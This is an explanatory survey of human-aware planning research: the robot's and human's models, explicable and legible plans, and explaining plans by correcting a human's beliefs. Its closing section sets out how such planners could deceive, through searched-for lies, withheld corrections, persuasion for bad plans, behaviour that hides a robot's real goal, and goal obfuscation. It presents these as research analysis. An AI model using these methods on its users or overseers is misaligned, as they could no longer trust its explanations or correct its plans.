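# Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati's "Human-Aware Planning Revisited: A Tale of Three Models"

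## The three models, and what makes behaviour explicable or legible

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance a sequence of actions for reaching a goal. Classical planning deals with one agent, such as a robot or a scheduling program, and that agent's own description of the task. Human-aware planning also considers the people who work beside the robot, command it or just watch it. A plan that is good in theory can still get in their way or baffle them.

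*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (2018), by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati of Arizona State University, argues that an agent working with a human has to plan with three models: its own model of the task, its model of the human, and the human's model of it. The paper is a short survey of their own recent work, and it shares its subtitle, "A Tale of Three Models", with Chakraborti's doctoral dissertation of the same year. The programme of the *EXplainable AI Planning* workshop at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling in Delft lists the paper for 25 June 2018. Their later citations of it also list a workshop on explainable AI at IJCAI-ECAI, a general AI conference held that year.

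### Plans and their cost

A planning model describes a task using facts that can be true or false, such as "the corridor from P1 to P8 is clear". It lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and the actions available. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that make some facts true and others false.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid in a model M if, when the actions are applied in order from the initial state, each action's preconditions hold and the goal holds at the end. The cost of a plan π in M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan is valid in M, and infinite otherwise. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost.

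A plan's cost depends on the model used to evaluate it. The same sequence of actions can be low-cost in one model, high-cost in another and impossible in a third, and the framework is based on these differences.

### Three models in a collapsed building

Chakraborti and colleagues define a human-aware planning problem as a triple, (M^R, M^H_r, M^R_h). M^R is the robot's own planning model, M^H_r is the robot's model of the human, and M^R_h is the human's model of the robot. The superscript shows whom the model describes, and the subscript shows who holds it.

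The paper's running example is urban search and rescue. A robot moves through a building after a disaster while a human commander directs the operation from outside. The commander has a map from before the collapse, but rubble has since closed some passages and fallen walls have opened others. The robot does not report every change because that much detail would overwhelm the commander. M^R contains the building as it is now, along with the robot's actions (moving, clearing rubble, taking pictures) and its goal. M^R_h contains the same robot in the building as it was before the collapse. M^H_r contains the robot's assumptions about where the people on the team are, what they can do and what they want. In the paper's demonstrations the models differ mostly in the map, but the algorithms treat every difference alike. They would also handle a commander who doesn't know that the robot has lost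 the use of its hands or that its goal has changed.

An error in each model has a different effect. If M^R is wrong, the robot bases both its plans and its explanations on falsehoods until interaction with people corrects the model. If M^R_h is wrong, the robot's best route looks senseless to the commander. This case gets the most attention in the paper and is more tractable, since the robot can compare M^R_h with its own model, M^R. If M^H_r is wrong, the robot asks people to do things they cannot do, and it has no internal way to detect the error. The paper offers only an indirect sign. If the robot has explained its plan and the human is still dissatisfied, the robot can conclude that its model of the human is wrong and ask for more information.

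That inference looks shaky, because a bad estimate of M^R_h would produce the same symptom. The robot never sees the human's actual mental model and has only an approximation to work with, so Chakraborti and colleagues use the symbol M^R_h for both. But a plan can match the approximation perfectly and still surprise the commander. Later in the paper they return to this problem with models in which some elements are uncertain and carry probabilities. With k uncertain elements there are 2^k candidate mental models. In one demonstration the robot is unsure about four things (two corridors, whether its hands work, and whether clearing rubble requires a hand), so there are sixteen candidates.

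*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book from the same group, distinguishes executable models from models of expectation. The models that the robot and the human have of themselves are meant to be executable, meaning that each can carry out the plans its own model allows. M^R_h and M^H_r are models of expectation, and nothing guarantees that anyone can carry out what they contain. For example, the commander may expect the robot to take a route that it cannot drive.

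### From joint plans to expected plans

Formally, the solution to the triple is a joint plan, a sequence of robot and human actions that reaches the goals of both. In another of the rescue demonstrations, the robot is at P1 and has to collect data at P5, but it first needs tools from a teammate at P10 inside the building. In the best joint plan, the two meet at P4, which is on the robot's way.

The robot needs only M^R and M^H_r to compute that plan, and earlier human-aware planning mostly used just these two models. The robot modelled the people around it and accepted a worse plan for itself to get a better joint plan. *Explicability?*, a taxonomy of the field by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), mentions a household robot that does not vacuum while elderly residents are asleep.

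The tools example shows what M^R_h adds. The commander has a wrong map and expects the meeting at P10. The teammate has a different wrong map and expects to hand over the tools at P9. Neither expects P4, so the joint plan would puzzle both of them even though it is feasible and efficient.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had already described this as modelling one level deeper, since the robot needs a model of itself as the human sees it. Their illustration is a robot that has to darken a room. It can lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, and the people present don't know that, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan. (Three models did not prove to be the end of it: Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of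 Human-AI Symbiosis*, judged the existing accounts insufficient and extended them.)

### Explicable plans

A plan π is explicable, on the 2018 definition, if it meets two conditions:

- carried out from the robot's actual starting state, π reaches the goal in M^R;
- C(π, M^R_h) is close to the cost of the optimal plan in M^R_h.

The plan must work in reality, as far as the robot's model captures it, and must look sensible to someone with the human's beliefs. It need not be optimal for the robot.

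Three routes in the rescue demonstration satisfy the conditions to different degrees. The robot has to photograph a location, and the commander expects it to take the route that is best on her map. That route is no longer passable, so it fails the first condition. The robot's own optimal route runs through an opening that the collapse created. The commander's map doesn't show this opening, so the plan's cost in M^R_h is infinite and it fails the second condition. On the remaining route, the robot stops to clear a passage. This plan has a high cost for the robot but is possible in both models, and it comes closest to the commander's expectation, though she would have to learn that the corridor from P1 to P8 is closed before it looked optimal to her. The robot could also take its own optimal route and correct her map, an approach called model reconciliation.

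Chakraborti and colleagues do not say how close a plan must come to the human's expectations to count as explicable, and they allow measures other than cost, such as the similarity between plans. The choice of measure matters when, for example, two routes of equal cost run through opposite wings of the building. Both are perfectly explicable when measured by cost, but only the one the commander had in mind is when measured by similarity. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues use a general form in which a plan's score falls with its distance from the nearest plan the human expects, but they leave the distance function open.

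The second condition also presupposes that the robot has M^R_h. When the task is only to move from place to place, a planner can usually assume that people expect short paths. There is no such default for tasks that combine many kinds of action, so researchers have turned to human feedback.

Zhang and colleagues estimated explicability without trying to recover M^R_h. They assumed that people make sense of a robot by assigning its actions to tasks ("it is collecting the box", "it is storing it"), and find an action inexplicable when they can't assign it to any task. A plan's explicability is then the share of its actions that get a task label. The researchers trained a conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, on labelled examples to predict the labels people would give to a new plan, and they built the prediction into the planner's search. In simulation this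 made plans about 10% longer.

They then tested the method on a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but only the robot could tell which. Thirteen people recruited on campus labelled videos of eight problems, each solved once by a cost-optimal planner and once by the explicable one. Average explicability was 0.98 for the explicable planner and 0.78 for the optimal one, and the subjects' overall comprehensibility ratings were 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10. The difference is large, but the researchers had picked problems on which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, and the only label available was "building tower". The result shows that the method helps when the optimal plan would look odd, but gives little indication of how often that happens.

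In their 2019 taxonomy, Chakraborti and four colleagues raise a more basic objection, although four of the five had worked on the labelling study. They point out that people may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. They also doubt that a model learned from a crowd will fit the particular person in front of the robot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a different method that stays closer to the idea of expectation. People annotate whole plans, a regression model learns how their judgements depend on measurable distances between plans, and the planner uses the learned distance to guide its search. The doubt about whether a crowd's judgements fit a particular person applies to this method too.

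### Legible and predictable plans

Explicability assumes the observer knows the robot's goal. Often she does not, and researchers call behaviour "legible" when it helps her infer the goal. The 2018 paper does not define legibility. The definitions below come from a taxonomy by Chakraborti and colleagues, who wrote it because researchers were using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses.

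In the taxonomy, legibility and predictability are matters of degree, as explicability is. A legible plan reduces the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal by leaving as few goals as possible that fit what she has seen. A predictable plan reduces her uncertainty about the rest of the plan when she already knows the goal, by leaving as few ways as possible to complete it.

The authors illustrate the differences with an agent that moves from cell to cell on a grid and cannot go backwards. The picture for legibility shows three possible goals. The legible path reveals the goal with its first move, while another path leaves all three likely during its early steps.

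The picture for predictability shows one known goal and several shortest paths to it. An observer who expects the agent to be efficient would accept any of them, so all are explicable. After the first step, one path leaves a single efficient way to finish, while the others leave two. On those other paths, the observer cannot tell which way the agent will go until it has taken another step, so they are explicable but unpredictable early on.

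The picture for explicability shows the opposite case. The observer expects the agent to go straight to the goal, but the agent prefers a roundabout path because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The observer does not know about the arm, so the detour looks wasteful to her, and hence inexplicable. But once the agent has taken its first step along the detour, there is only one way to continue, so she can predict every remaining move without knowing the reason for the detour.

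This second mismatch can't arise until the agent has started to act. Before then, the observer can only anticipate plans she already considers reasonable, so a predictable plan must also be explicable. Once a surprising first step has narrowed the options, a plan can be predictable without being explicable. Explicability can also change during execution, since a move that looked pointless may make sense later.

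Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), like much of robotics, calls motion predictable when it matches what an observer expects for a known goal, which is closer to the taxonomy's "explicable". The meaning of "legible" varies less. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses the taxonomy's sense, and adds a point that connects legibility to the three models. The observer infers the goal using her own model of the robot, so the robot has to judge a plan's legibility in its estimate of that model. For example, a detour that indicates the left-hand door on the robot's map may tell the observer nothing about the goal if her map is different.

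Acting legibly usually makes an agent somewhat worse at its task. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) trained agents to cross tunnels while keeping to cells of one colour, then gave them increasing rewards for steps that distinguished their own colour preference from the others. At the strongest setting, their legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but their chance of crossing without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. Legibility can still be worthwhile when a person has to act on what she sees. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), fifteen people steered a robot that guessed their goal and helped them towards it. When the robot moved to show which goal it had inferred, the users' effort fell by 27%, because they saw earlier that it had understood them and could let it take over.

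### One observer, uncertain about the agent

The taxonomy treats the three notions separately, each with its own assumptions about what the observer knows. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021), Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues derived all three from a single account of the observer. She has several candidate models of the agent, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she watches. The likelihood she assigns to a behaviour under a given model depends on the behaviour's cost in that model. A common choice is to make the likelihood proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a large β means she expects the agent to be almost perfectly efficient.

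One further hypothesis, M^0, says that none of her candidate models is right. The authors represent it as an agent that acts at random, so that every behaviour is equally likely under it, and they give it a low prior. The three notions then become three questions about the observer's beliefs after she has seen the start of the behaviour:

- Explicability is the probability she gives to all her explicit models together, that is, to everything except M^0.
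- Legibility is the probability she gives to those explicit models that have the true goal, or the true value of whatever feature the agent wants to convey.
- Predictability is the probability she gives to what the agent will in fact do next, averaged over her models.

The older definitions are special cases. If the observer has one explicit model besides M^0, judges only complete plans and gives suboptimal plans zero probability, the result is the all-or-nothing form of explicability. If M^0 has a prior of zero and the candidate models differ only in their goals, the result is the older form of legibility. Predictability also requires a zero prior on M^0, but the single explicit model is the agent's own.

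The extra hypothesis changes how some behaviour is classified. In the paper's example, a manager watches an office robot that she believes is delivering either coffee or mail. One opening move lies on a shortest path to both destinations, so it is explicable but not legible. Another lies on a shortest path only for coffee, so it is both explicable and legible. A third option, a long detour, makes no sense for mail and almost none for coffee. Under the older definition, the detour signals coffee very well because it rules out mail.

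An example with invented numbers shows how M^0 changes that conclusion. Let coffee and mail each have a prior of 0.45 and M^0 a prior of 0.1. Suppose the detour has a likelihood of 0.001 if the goal is coffee, zero if it is mail, and 0.01 under M^0. By Bayes' rule, the manager now gives coffee a probability of about 0.31 and M^0 about 0.69. She thinks it more likely that she does not understand the robot, or that it is broken, than that it is fetching coffee. If M^0 had a prior of zero, the same detour would have made her certain that the goal was coffee. Sreedharan and colleagues state the general result, that inexplicable plans are also illegible, as a property of their account.

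It also follows that a plan's explicability depends on its alternatives. Suppose a robot takes a slightly wasteful route through a building, and several better routes are then added. The robot's route is no further from the optimum than before, but the observer is more surprised by it because the robot has passed over more good options. A definition based only on distance from the best plan does not account for this.

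It seems right that an observer should be able to lose confidence in her whole picture of the robot, and older accounts of legibility did not allow for this. But there is little evidence that people actually update in this way, since the authors had run only preliminary user studies when they published. They also assume that the observer does not suspect the robot of adapting its behaviour for her benefit. If she did, she might read the detour as a signal. The account covers only single encounters. Someone who has watched the robot take the same odd detour every morning for a month has presumably found some explanation for it, but the mathematics does not yet include a way for M^0 to turn into a new, specific hypothesis.

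## Explanation as correcting the human's model

An explicable plan can be far from optimal for the robot, and sometimes no plan can do what the human expects. With model reconciliation, the robot keeps its best plan and corrects the human's beliefs until the plan makes sense to her. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) defined the problem formally in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier work had mostly justified plans using the planner's own model, which helps an engineer who knows that model but not a user who has a different one in mind.

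The problem begins with a plan π* that is optimal in M^R but not in M^R_h, the human's model of the robot (M^H in the 2017 paper's notation). An explanation, E, is a set of corrections to M^R_h. Each correction adds or removes a single item, such as a precondition, an effect or a fact about the starting state. Each also has to agree with M^R, so the robot tells the human only what it believes. If M̂ is the human's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

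C(π*, M̂) = min over all π of C(π, M̂).

In other words, she sees no better plan than the robot's. The 2018 survey omits this condition from its definition of the shortest complete explanation, apparently because of a numbering error, so an empty explanation would qualify.

An explanation has to show that the robot's plan is the best one, not just that it can work. In the rescue example, two corrections (the passages from P6 to P7 and from P7 to P5 are open) make the robot's best route possible on the commander's map, but she would still prefer the route she had in mind. The robot therefore has to add a third correction, that the corridor from P1 to P8 is closed. If she asks why the robot didn't choose a specific alternative, called a foil, the explanation only has to show that the robot's plan works and costs less than the foil.

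### One correction or two: the Fetch robot

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the types of explanation with the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot may topple over if it drives with its arm out or its torso raised, so in its model, moving has two preconditions, a tucked arm and a lowered torso. The "tuck" action achieves both at once, and a separate "crouch" action lowers only the torso. The human doesn't know about the two preconditions, and she thinks tucking leaves the torso where it is.

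The task is to carry a block to another location. The robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The tuck looks like a wasted step to the human.

Telling her one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm, fixes this. She now sees that the tuck is necessary, and the plan is optimal in her model even though she knows nothing about the torso. But if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the explanation no longer works. She still believes that tucking doesn't lower the torso, so she expects the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the robot's plan looks to her as if it will fail.

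A two-part explanation avoids the problem: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it. If all actions have the same cost, crouching would then look as good to her as tucking, but no action would look better. If she later learns that the arm must be tucked too, tucking becomes the only single action that meets both requirements.

The one-part explanation is minimally complete, meaning no smaller set of corrections makes the plan optimal in her model. The two-part explanation is minimally monotonic, meaning it is the smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whatever further true corrections she receives. The 2017 paper compares both with two simpler methods, which list differences between the models without checking what each difference contributes.

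| Type of explanation | Contents | Corrections for the Fetch | Plan always optimal for the human? | Always survives later corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete | Smallest set that makes the plan optimal | 1 | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | Smallest set that keeps it optimal | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Plan patch | Every difference about actions in the plan | 3 | No | No |

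The plan patch can contain irrelevant details and still fail, because the human's mistake may concern an action that the robot's plan doesn't use. The minimally complete explanation is the natural choice for a single encounter, but the monotonic one is safer if the human and robot will keep interacting.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, point out that the single correction for the Fetch is not one of the two in the monotonic explanation. Monotonic explanations needn't be unique, however, and the Fetch models allow a second pair of corrections: moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso. This pair holds up equally well under later discoveries and includes the single correction. A robot that chose this pair could therefore give the short explanation first and extend it later.

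### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the planner searches through models instead of plans:

1. It writes both models as sets of elementary statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", so that their differences form a list.
2. It starts from M^R_h, with no corrections.
3. It takes the candidate model with the fewest corrections so far and computes the cheapest plan in it. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, the search stops and returns the corrections.
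4. Otherwise it creates a new candidate for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone, and goes back to step 3.

Since the search tries smaller sets of corrections first, the first explanation it finds is also the shortest. To save time, it prioritizes corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently appears optimal, because any explanation must still include at least one of these.

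The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from M^R and looking for the largest set of corrections that the robot can leave out without the plan ever ceasing to be optimal. The remaining corrections form the explanation. If leaving out a set of corrections makes the plan suboptimal, leaving out more can't help, so the search can skip every larger set that contains it. On four problems with 1,024 possible models each, the search examined between 32 and 128 models per problem.

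Both searches are slow because d differences allow 2^d models, each of which is a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues tested them on standard planning problems, making the "human" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In BlocksWorld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, going from 3 to 10 differences raised the time to find a minimally complete explanation from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem, and from 18.2 to 6,849.9 seconds (nearly two hours) on another.

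The search shortened explanations more in some domains than in others. In BlocksWorld and a Mars rover domain, each with ten differences, one to three corrections were enough. In a logistics domain with five differences, explanations still needed four or five corrections. The researchers also tried replacing the optimality test with quicker checks. On two logistics problems, this version returned three corrections where the minimum was five, so those explanations can't have been complete.

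*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) showed that much of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In the most common form of model reconciliation, deciding whether a sufficiently short explanation exists is Σ₂^P-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice holds up against every possible reply. Here the choice is a set of corrections to the human's model, and the replies are rival plans that might have a lower cost. Most complexity theorists think Σ₂^P-complete problems are harder than any in NP.

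That result concerns the worst case, so better methods may still help in practice. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses a propositional logic solver to look for minimum explanations. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, observe that most methods still search blindly. One of their two alternatives recasts the task as a contest between a leader, who proposes the corrections, and a follower, who checks whether they work. Existing planners for such contests can then do the search.

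### Choosing between explaining and conforming

A robot doesn't have to choose between a fully explicable plan and a full explanation of its best one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, introduced an algorithm called MEGA (MEGA* in the 2018 survey) that chooses a plan and an explanation together. The plan has to work in M^R and be optimal in the human's corrected model. Among the pairs that meet these conditions, the algorithm minimises

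|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*),

where |E| is the number of corrections and C* is the cost of the robot's own best plan. The constant α says how many corrections the robot would give to save one unit of plan cost. A robot with a poor radio link should have a low α and behave more as people expect.

In the rescue example, the route on which the robot clears a passage needs one correction, and the robot's best route needs three. If clearing the passage adds d to the cost, the robot should clear it when αd is less than 2. Even at α = 0, the robot has to give that one correction. Under earlier methods for explicable planning, the robot would have taken this route without saying anything.

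In another example, a Mars rover's storage has been enlarged, but the Martian watching it knows only its old, very cautious routine. Once in position, the rover can photograph its target with one action, while the Martian expects six, including taking and reporting soil and rock samples. Explaining the change can take up to six corrections, so if the Martian is impatient, the rover may do better to follow the old routine.

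Average figures from a user study by the same group show how α changes the choice. A "balanced" plan has some extra cost in exchange for a shorter explanation.

| Plan | Average corrections | Average plan cost | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

The explicable plan has the lowest value when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's optimal plan when α is above 0.5. The calculation is only illustrative, because the three rows are averages over different sets of problems (124, 25 and 40 cases).

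The formula counts the length of the explanation and the extra cost to the robot, but not the human's effort in working through the plan or the explanation. The user studies suggest that this effort matters.

### What people did with the explanations

In a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with maps of a disaster site. In the first, 22 people played the robot. For each of twelve plans, each person saw the true map, the plan and a teammate's outdated map, and had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal.

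The 12 people who got no further instructions mostly marked every difference. The other 10, whom the researchers asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find the short explanation but didn't favour it unprompted, at least on maps with few differences. The experiment can't show that people naturally explain plans by correcting models, because the task was to correct a map.

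The participants also rated the map corrections. Most agreed that corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient. In their 2018 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues report a stronger result, that participants considered corrections both necessary and sufficient. Many participants added notes in their own words, some comparing the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

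In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that a plan would work. But the analysis covers only people who asked, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

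People asked less often about explicable plans, as the theory predicts, but they still did so about a third of the time. Such a plan was already optimal on their own map, so there was nothing to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. The 2021 journal version also reports that, about 40% of the time, people did not ask about a plan that was suboptimal on their map. The exact rates call for some caution because the 2018 paper bases them on 382 cases in which the plan needed explaining, 25 with balanced plans and 40 with explicable ones, but 27 people with twelve maps each make only 324.

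### When the robot doesn't know the human's model

All of this assumes that the robot has M^R_h, which it rarely does. It might instead have a set of candidate models, such as the sixteen in the earlier rescue example, and an explanation that works for one may fail for another.

The planner can look for a conformant explanation, a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every candidate. Sreedharan and colleagues show in the 2021 paper that it can build two models instead of checking every candidate. In one, every uncertain item makes the task as easy as possible, and in the other, as hard as possible. A plan that works in the hardest model works in every candidate, and if the easiest model has no better plan, no candidate does. With sixteen candidates this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for handling them one at a time, but with two candidates it saved no time.

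The method also works for several people with different beliefs. In the earlier example where the robot needed tools, three corrections justify the meeting at P4 to both the commander and the teammate inside the building. One correction, that the path from P4 to P5 is clear, is included only for the teammate.

The drawback is that people hear things they already know. In the example with sixteen candidates, the robot tells the commander that clearing rubble requires a hand, which she already knew. It could ask first and explain only if her answer shows a need (though it could also use questions to exploit what she doesn't know, as the discussion of deception covers). The tests in the 2021 paper don't suggest that asking first saves much talking. Questions and corrections together outnumbered the corrections in the conformant explanation on 19 of 30 problems and were fewer on only 4. Neither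 method guarantees anything if the human's real model is not among the candidates.

More recent work does without a list of candidates. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) proposes a dialogue through which a robot that does not know the human's model can arrive at an explanation. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to infer the disagreement from the question itself. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", the language model picks out the action and the object and checks them against the robot's records in a fixed order:

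1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact perform the action now? If so, there is no disagreement to explain.
3. Has it detected such an object in the current scene?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action, or has the robot never learned it?

The first check that accounts for the problem provides the explanation. The user can then object ("But the drawer is actually closed!"), and the robot either changes its own model or suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view. This covers a case that the 2017 formulation sets aside, where the human is right and the robot is wrong. But the method only explains why the robot can't do something, which is simpler than showing that a plan is better than the alternatives. It also relies on the language model to match the user's words to the right object.

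### When people are not perfect planners

A complete explanation leaves the human with a model in which the robot's plan is optimal, but she may not be able to see that it is. The definition assumes that she plans as well as the robot does, and the second experiment gives good reason to doubt this.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption. The robot could require only that its plan be within some margin of the optimum in her model, or it could compare the plan with only the few alternatives she is likely to think of. Both would help with someone who ignores small differences in plan quality or considers only a handful of routes, provided the robot can estimate the margin or guess the alternatives. Neither would help the people who asked about explicable plans. They already had a map on which the plan was optimal, so they lacked the reasoning from the map to that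 conclusion.

Some recent systems address how to convey that reasoning. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) presents COMPASS, which leaves the plan unchanged and adapts a language model's explanations to an estimate of the user's cognitive state, updated from her feedback. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users question a planner through a group of language-model agents. In the version tested with users, the explanations are about which goals conflict. Neither system removes the need for corrections, since a clear argument based on a wrong map would still mislead. But a robot could add to its corrections a short comparison of the costs of the main alternatives, as some of the explainers in the first experiment did unprompted.

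## How the same models allow deception

Only the rule that every correction must agree with M^R keeps explanations honest in model reconciliation. Without it, false corrections could make the robot's plan look optimal to the human just as well as true ones. Chakraborti and colleagues briefly note in the 2018 paper that a planner without the rule could give explanations that are false according to its own model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati work out what happens when a designer drops the rule.

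### Two true corrections or one lie

Their example is set in a damaged building. A supervisor called Dave, who has only the original blueprint, asks the robot for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans to go through the pump and fan room. The blueprint shows direct routes to the pool from the engine room, so Dave asks why the robot isn't taking one of them. Rubble blocks those routes, and the robot's plan is the best available.

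The shortest true explanation needs two corrections, each giving the location of some rubble, after which Dave sees no better route. Later that day he learns that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way, so the robot has to add that this area is blocked too. A different pair of true corrections would still have explained the robot's route after Dave learned about the wall.

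If the robot lies, it needs only one correction. It can say that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble is blocking the door. Either statement rules out all the direct routes. A planner that looks for the fewest corrections and can use false ones will therefore choose a lie, even if its goal is the one its team gave it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first statement a lie of omission, because the robot denies something in its own model. They call the second a lie of commission, because the robot makes up something that isn't in its model. The distinction depends partly on how the model is written. "There is no door" deletes a fact from a model that lists doors, but adds one to a model that lists walls.

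To find a lie of omission, the planner runs the usual search with an empty model as its target instead of M^R, so it can only delete parts of the human's model. Such a lie is possible only when the human knows enough to doubt the plan but not enough to see that it is right. For example, the Fetch robot's user might know that the robot must tuck its arm and lower its torso before moving, but not that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. She would then expect the plan to fail. The robot can tell her the missing fact, or it can falsely claim that it doesn't need to lower its torso. The false claim removes a true belief and makes the plan look optimal to her, though in this example it is no shorter than the true explanation.

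### Leaving mistakes uncorrected

A "lie of omission" usually means the milder act of keeping quiet and letting someone go on believing a falsehood. A robot that gives a minimally complete explanation does this by design, since it corrects only the mistakes that make its plan look wrong. After the two true corrections, Dave still didn't know about the collapsed wall, and he could have made other decisions based on the old map. An explicable plan can leave all his mistakes in place, because the robot explains nothing.

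The 2018 paper uses "lying by omission" in roughly its everyday sense, for a robot that asks questions before it explains. In its example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She does, so the plan is optimal in every model she might have, and the robot says no more. The omission seems harmless in this case, but her answers can also reveal gaps in her knowledge. If a gap makes the plan look good, the robot can leave it uncorrected.

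Chakraborti and Kambhampati find this worrying but consistent with how people explain things, since they too choose what to mention. The two leave open what the robot should do. A sensible test would be whether the uncorrected belief affects what the person does next. The search for a minimal explanation can't include that test, because it covers only the plan in question.

### Searching for a lie

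A search for a truthful explanation covers only the differences between the two models. A lie of commission can use any statement in either model, true or not, so the space of possible models is much larger. Chakraborti and Kambhampati put its size on the order of 2^(|M^R| + |M^R_h|), where the exponent is the number of statements in the two models combined.

Suppose the two models have 100 statements each and share 95 of them. They differ in ten statements, so a truthful search has at most 2^10 = 1,024 candidate models. A liar can keep or drop any of the 105 distinct statements, which gives about 4 × 10^31 candidates. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with human experience, in which telling the truth takes less thought than inventing a lie.

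However, the comparison overstates the protection. The search tries small changes first, and there are only 105 ways to change one statement. If a single false statement is enough, as it was with Dave, the planner finds it after checking at most 106 models, including the uncorrected one. Finding a true explanation with two corrections could require checking 56. The search for a lie becomes very long only when the lie must combine several false statements.

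The robot could also invent something that appears in neither model. In one version of the story, it warns Dave about a Wumpus, a monster from a textbook AI puzzle. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest generating plausible new actions from a database of related and opposite words, a technique used in story-generating software. A present-day language model could do this easily.

In all these cases the robot lies about a plan that is its best. But if the plan only has to look optimal to the human, M^R is no longer needed, and the robot can defend a bad plan as convincingly as a good one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this the persuasion process. It is the most troubling variant, since the human loses both the true reasons for the plan and the assurance that it is good.

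### Deception without a false statement

A robot can also mislead people through its actions. In another version of the story, it takes the route Dave expects, climbs over the rubble and never mentions the damage. Dave sees nothing odd, but the robot's real goal is to relax by the pool, and the expected route happens to lead there. The plan still counts as explicable because the definition of explicability doesn't require the robot and Dave to have the same goal in mind.

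*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of this kind of deception. The less probability the observer gives the agent's true model after watching a behaviour, the more deceptive that behaviour is. Explicable plans can get the worst possible score because they are most useful when the observer has never considered the true model and so gives it a probability of zero. A plan that fits her expectations then strengthens her false beliefs. The paper suggests treating such plans as white lies, since their purpose is to make the interaction easier. It also describes a milder option, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in M^R and picks the one closest to what she expects.

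Legibility helps an observer infer the agent's goal, and the same approach can be reversed to hide that goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, use one algorithm for both purposes. The observer knows the possible goals but gets only partial information about the agent's actions. A legible plan leaves at most j goals consistent with that information, and an obfuscated plan leaves at least k. The designer switches between the two by changing the test that ends the search and the estimate that guides it.

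A single plan can be clear to a friendly observer and ambiguous to an adversary. In an example from the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, which are split evenly between two factories. The friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but the adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from the same factory, the friend knows which two it is carrying, while the adversary is left with six possible pairs.

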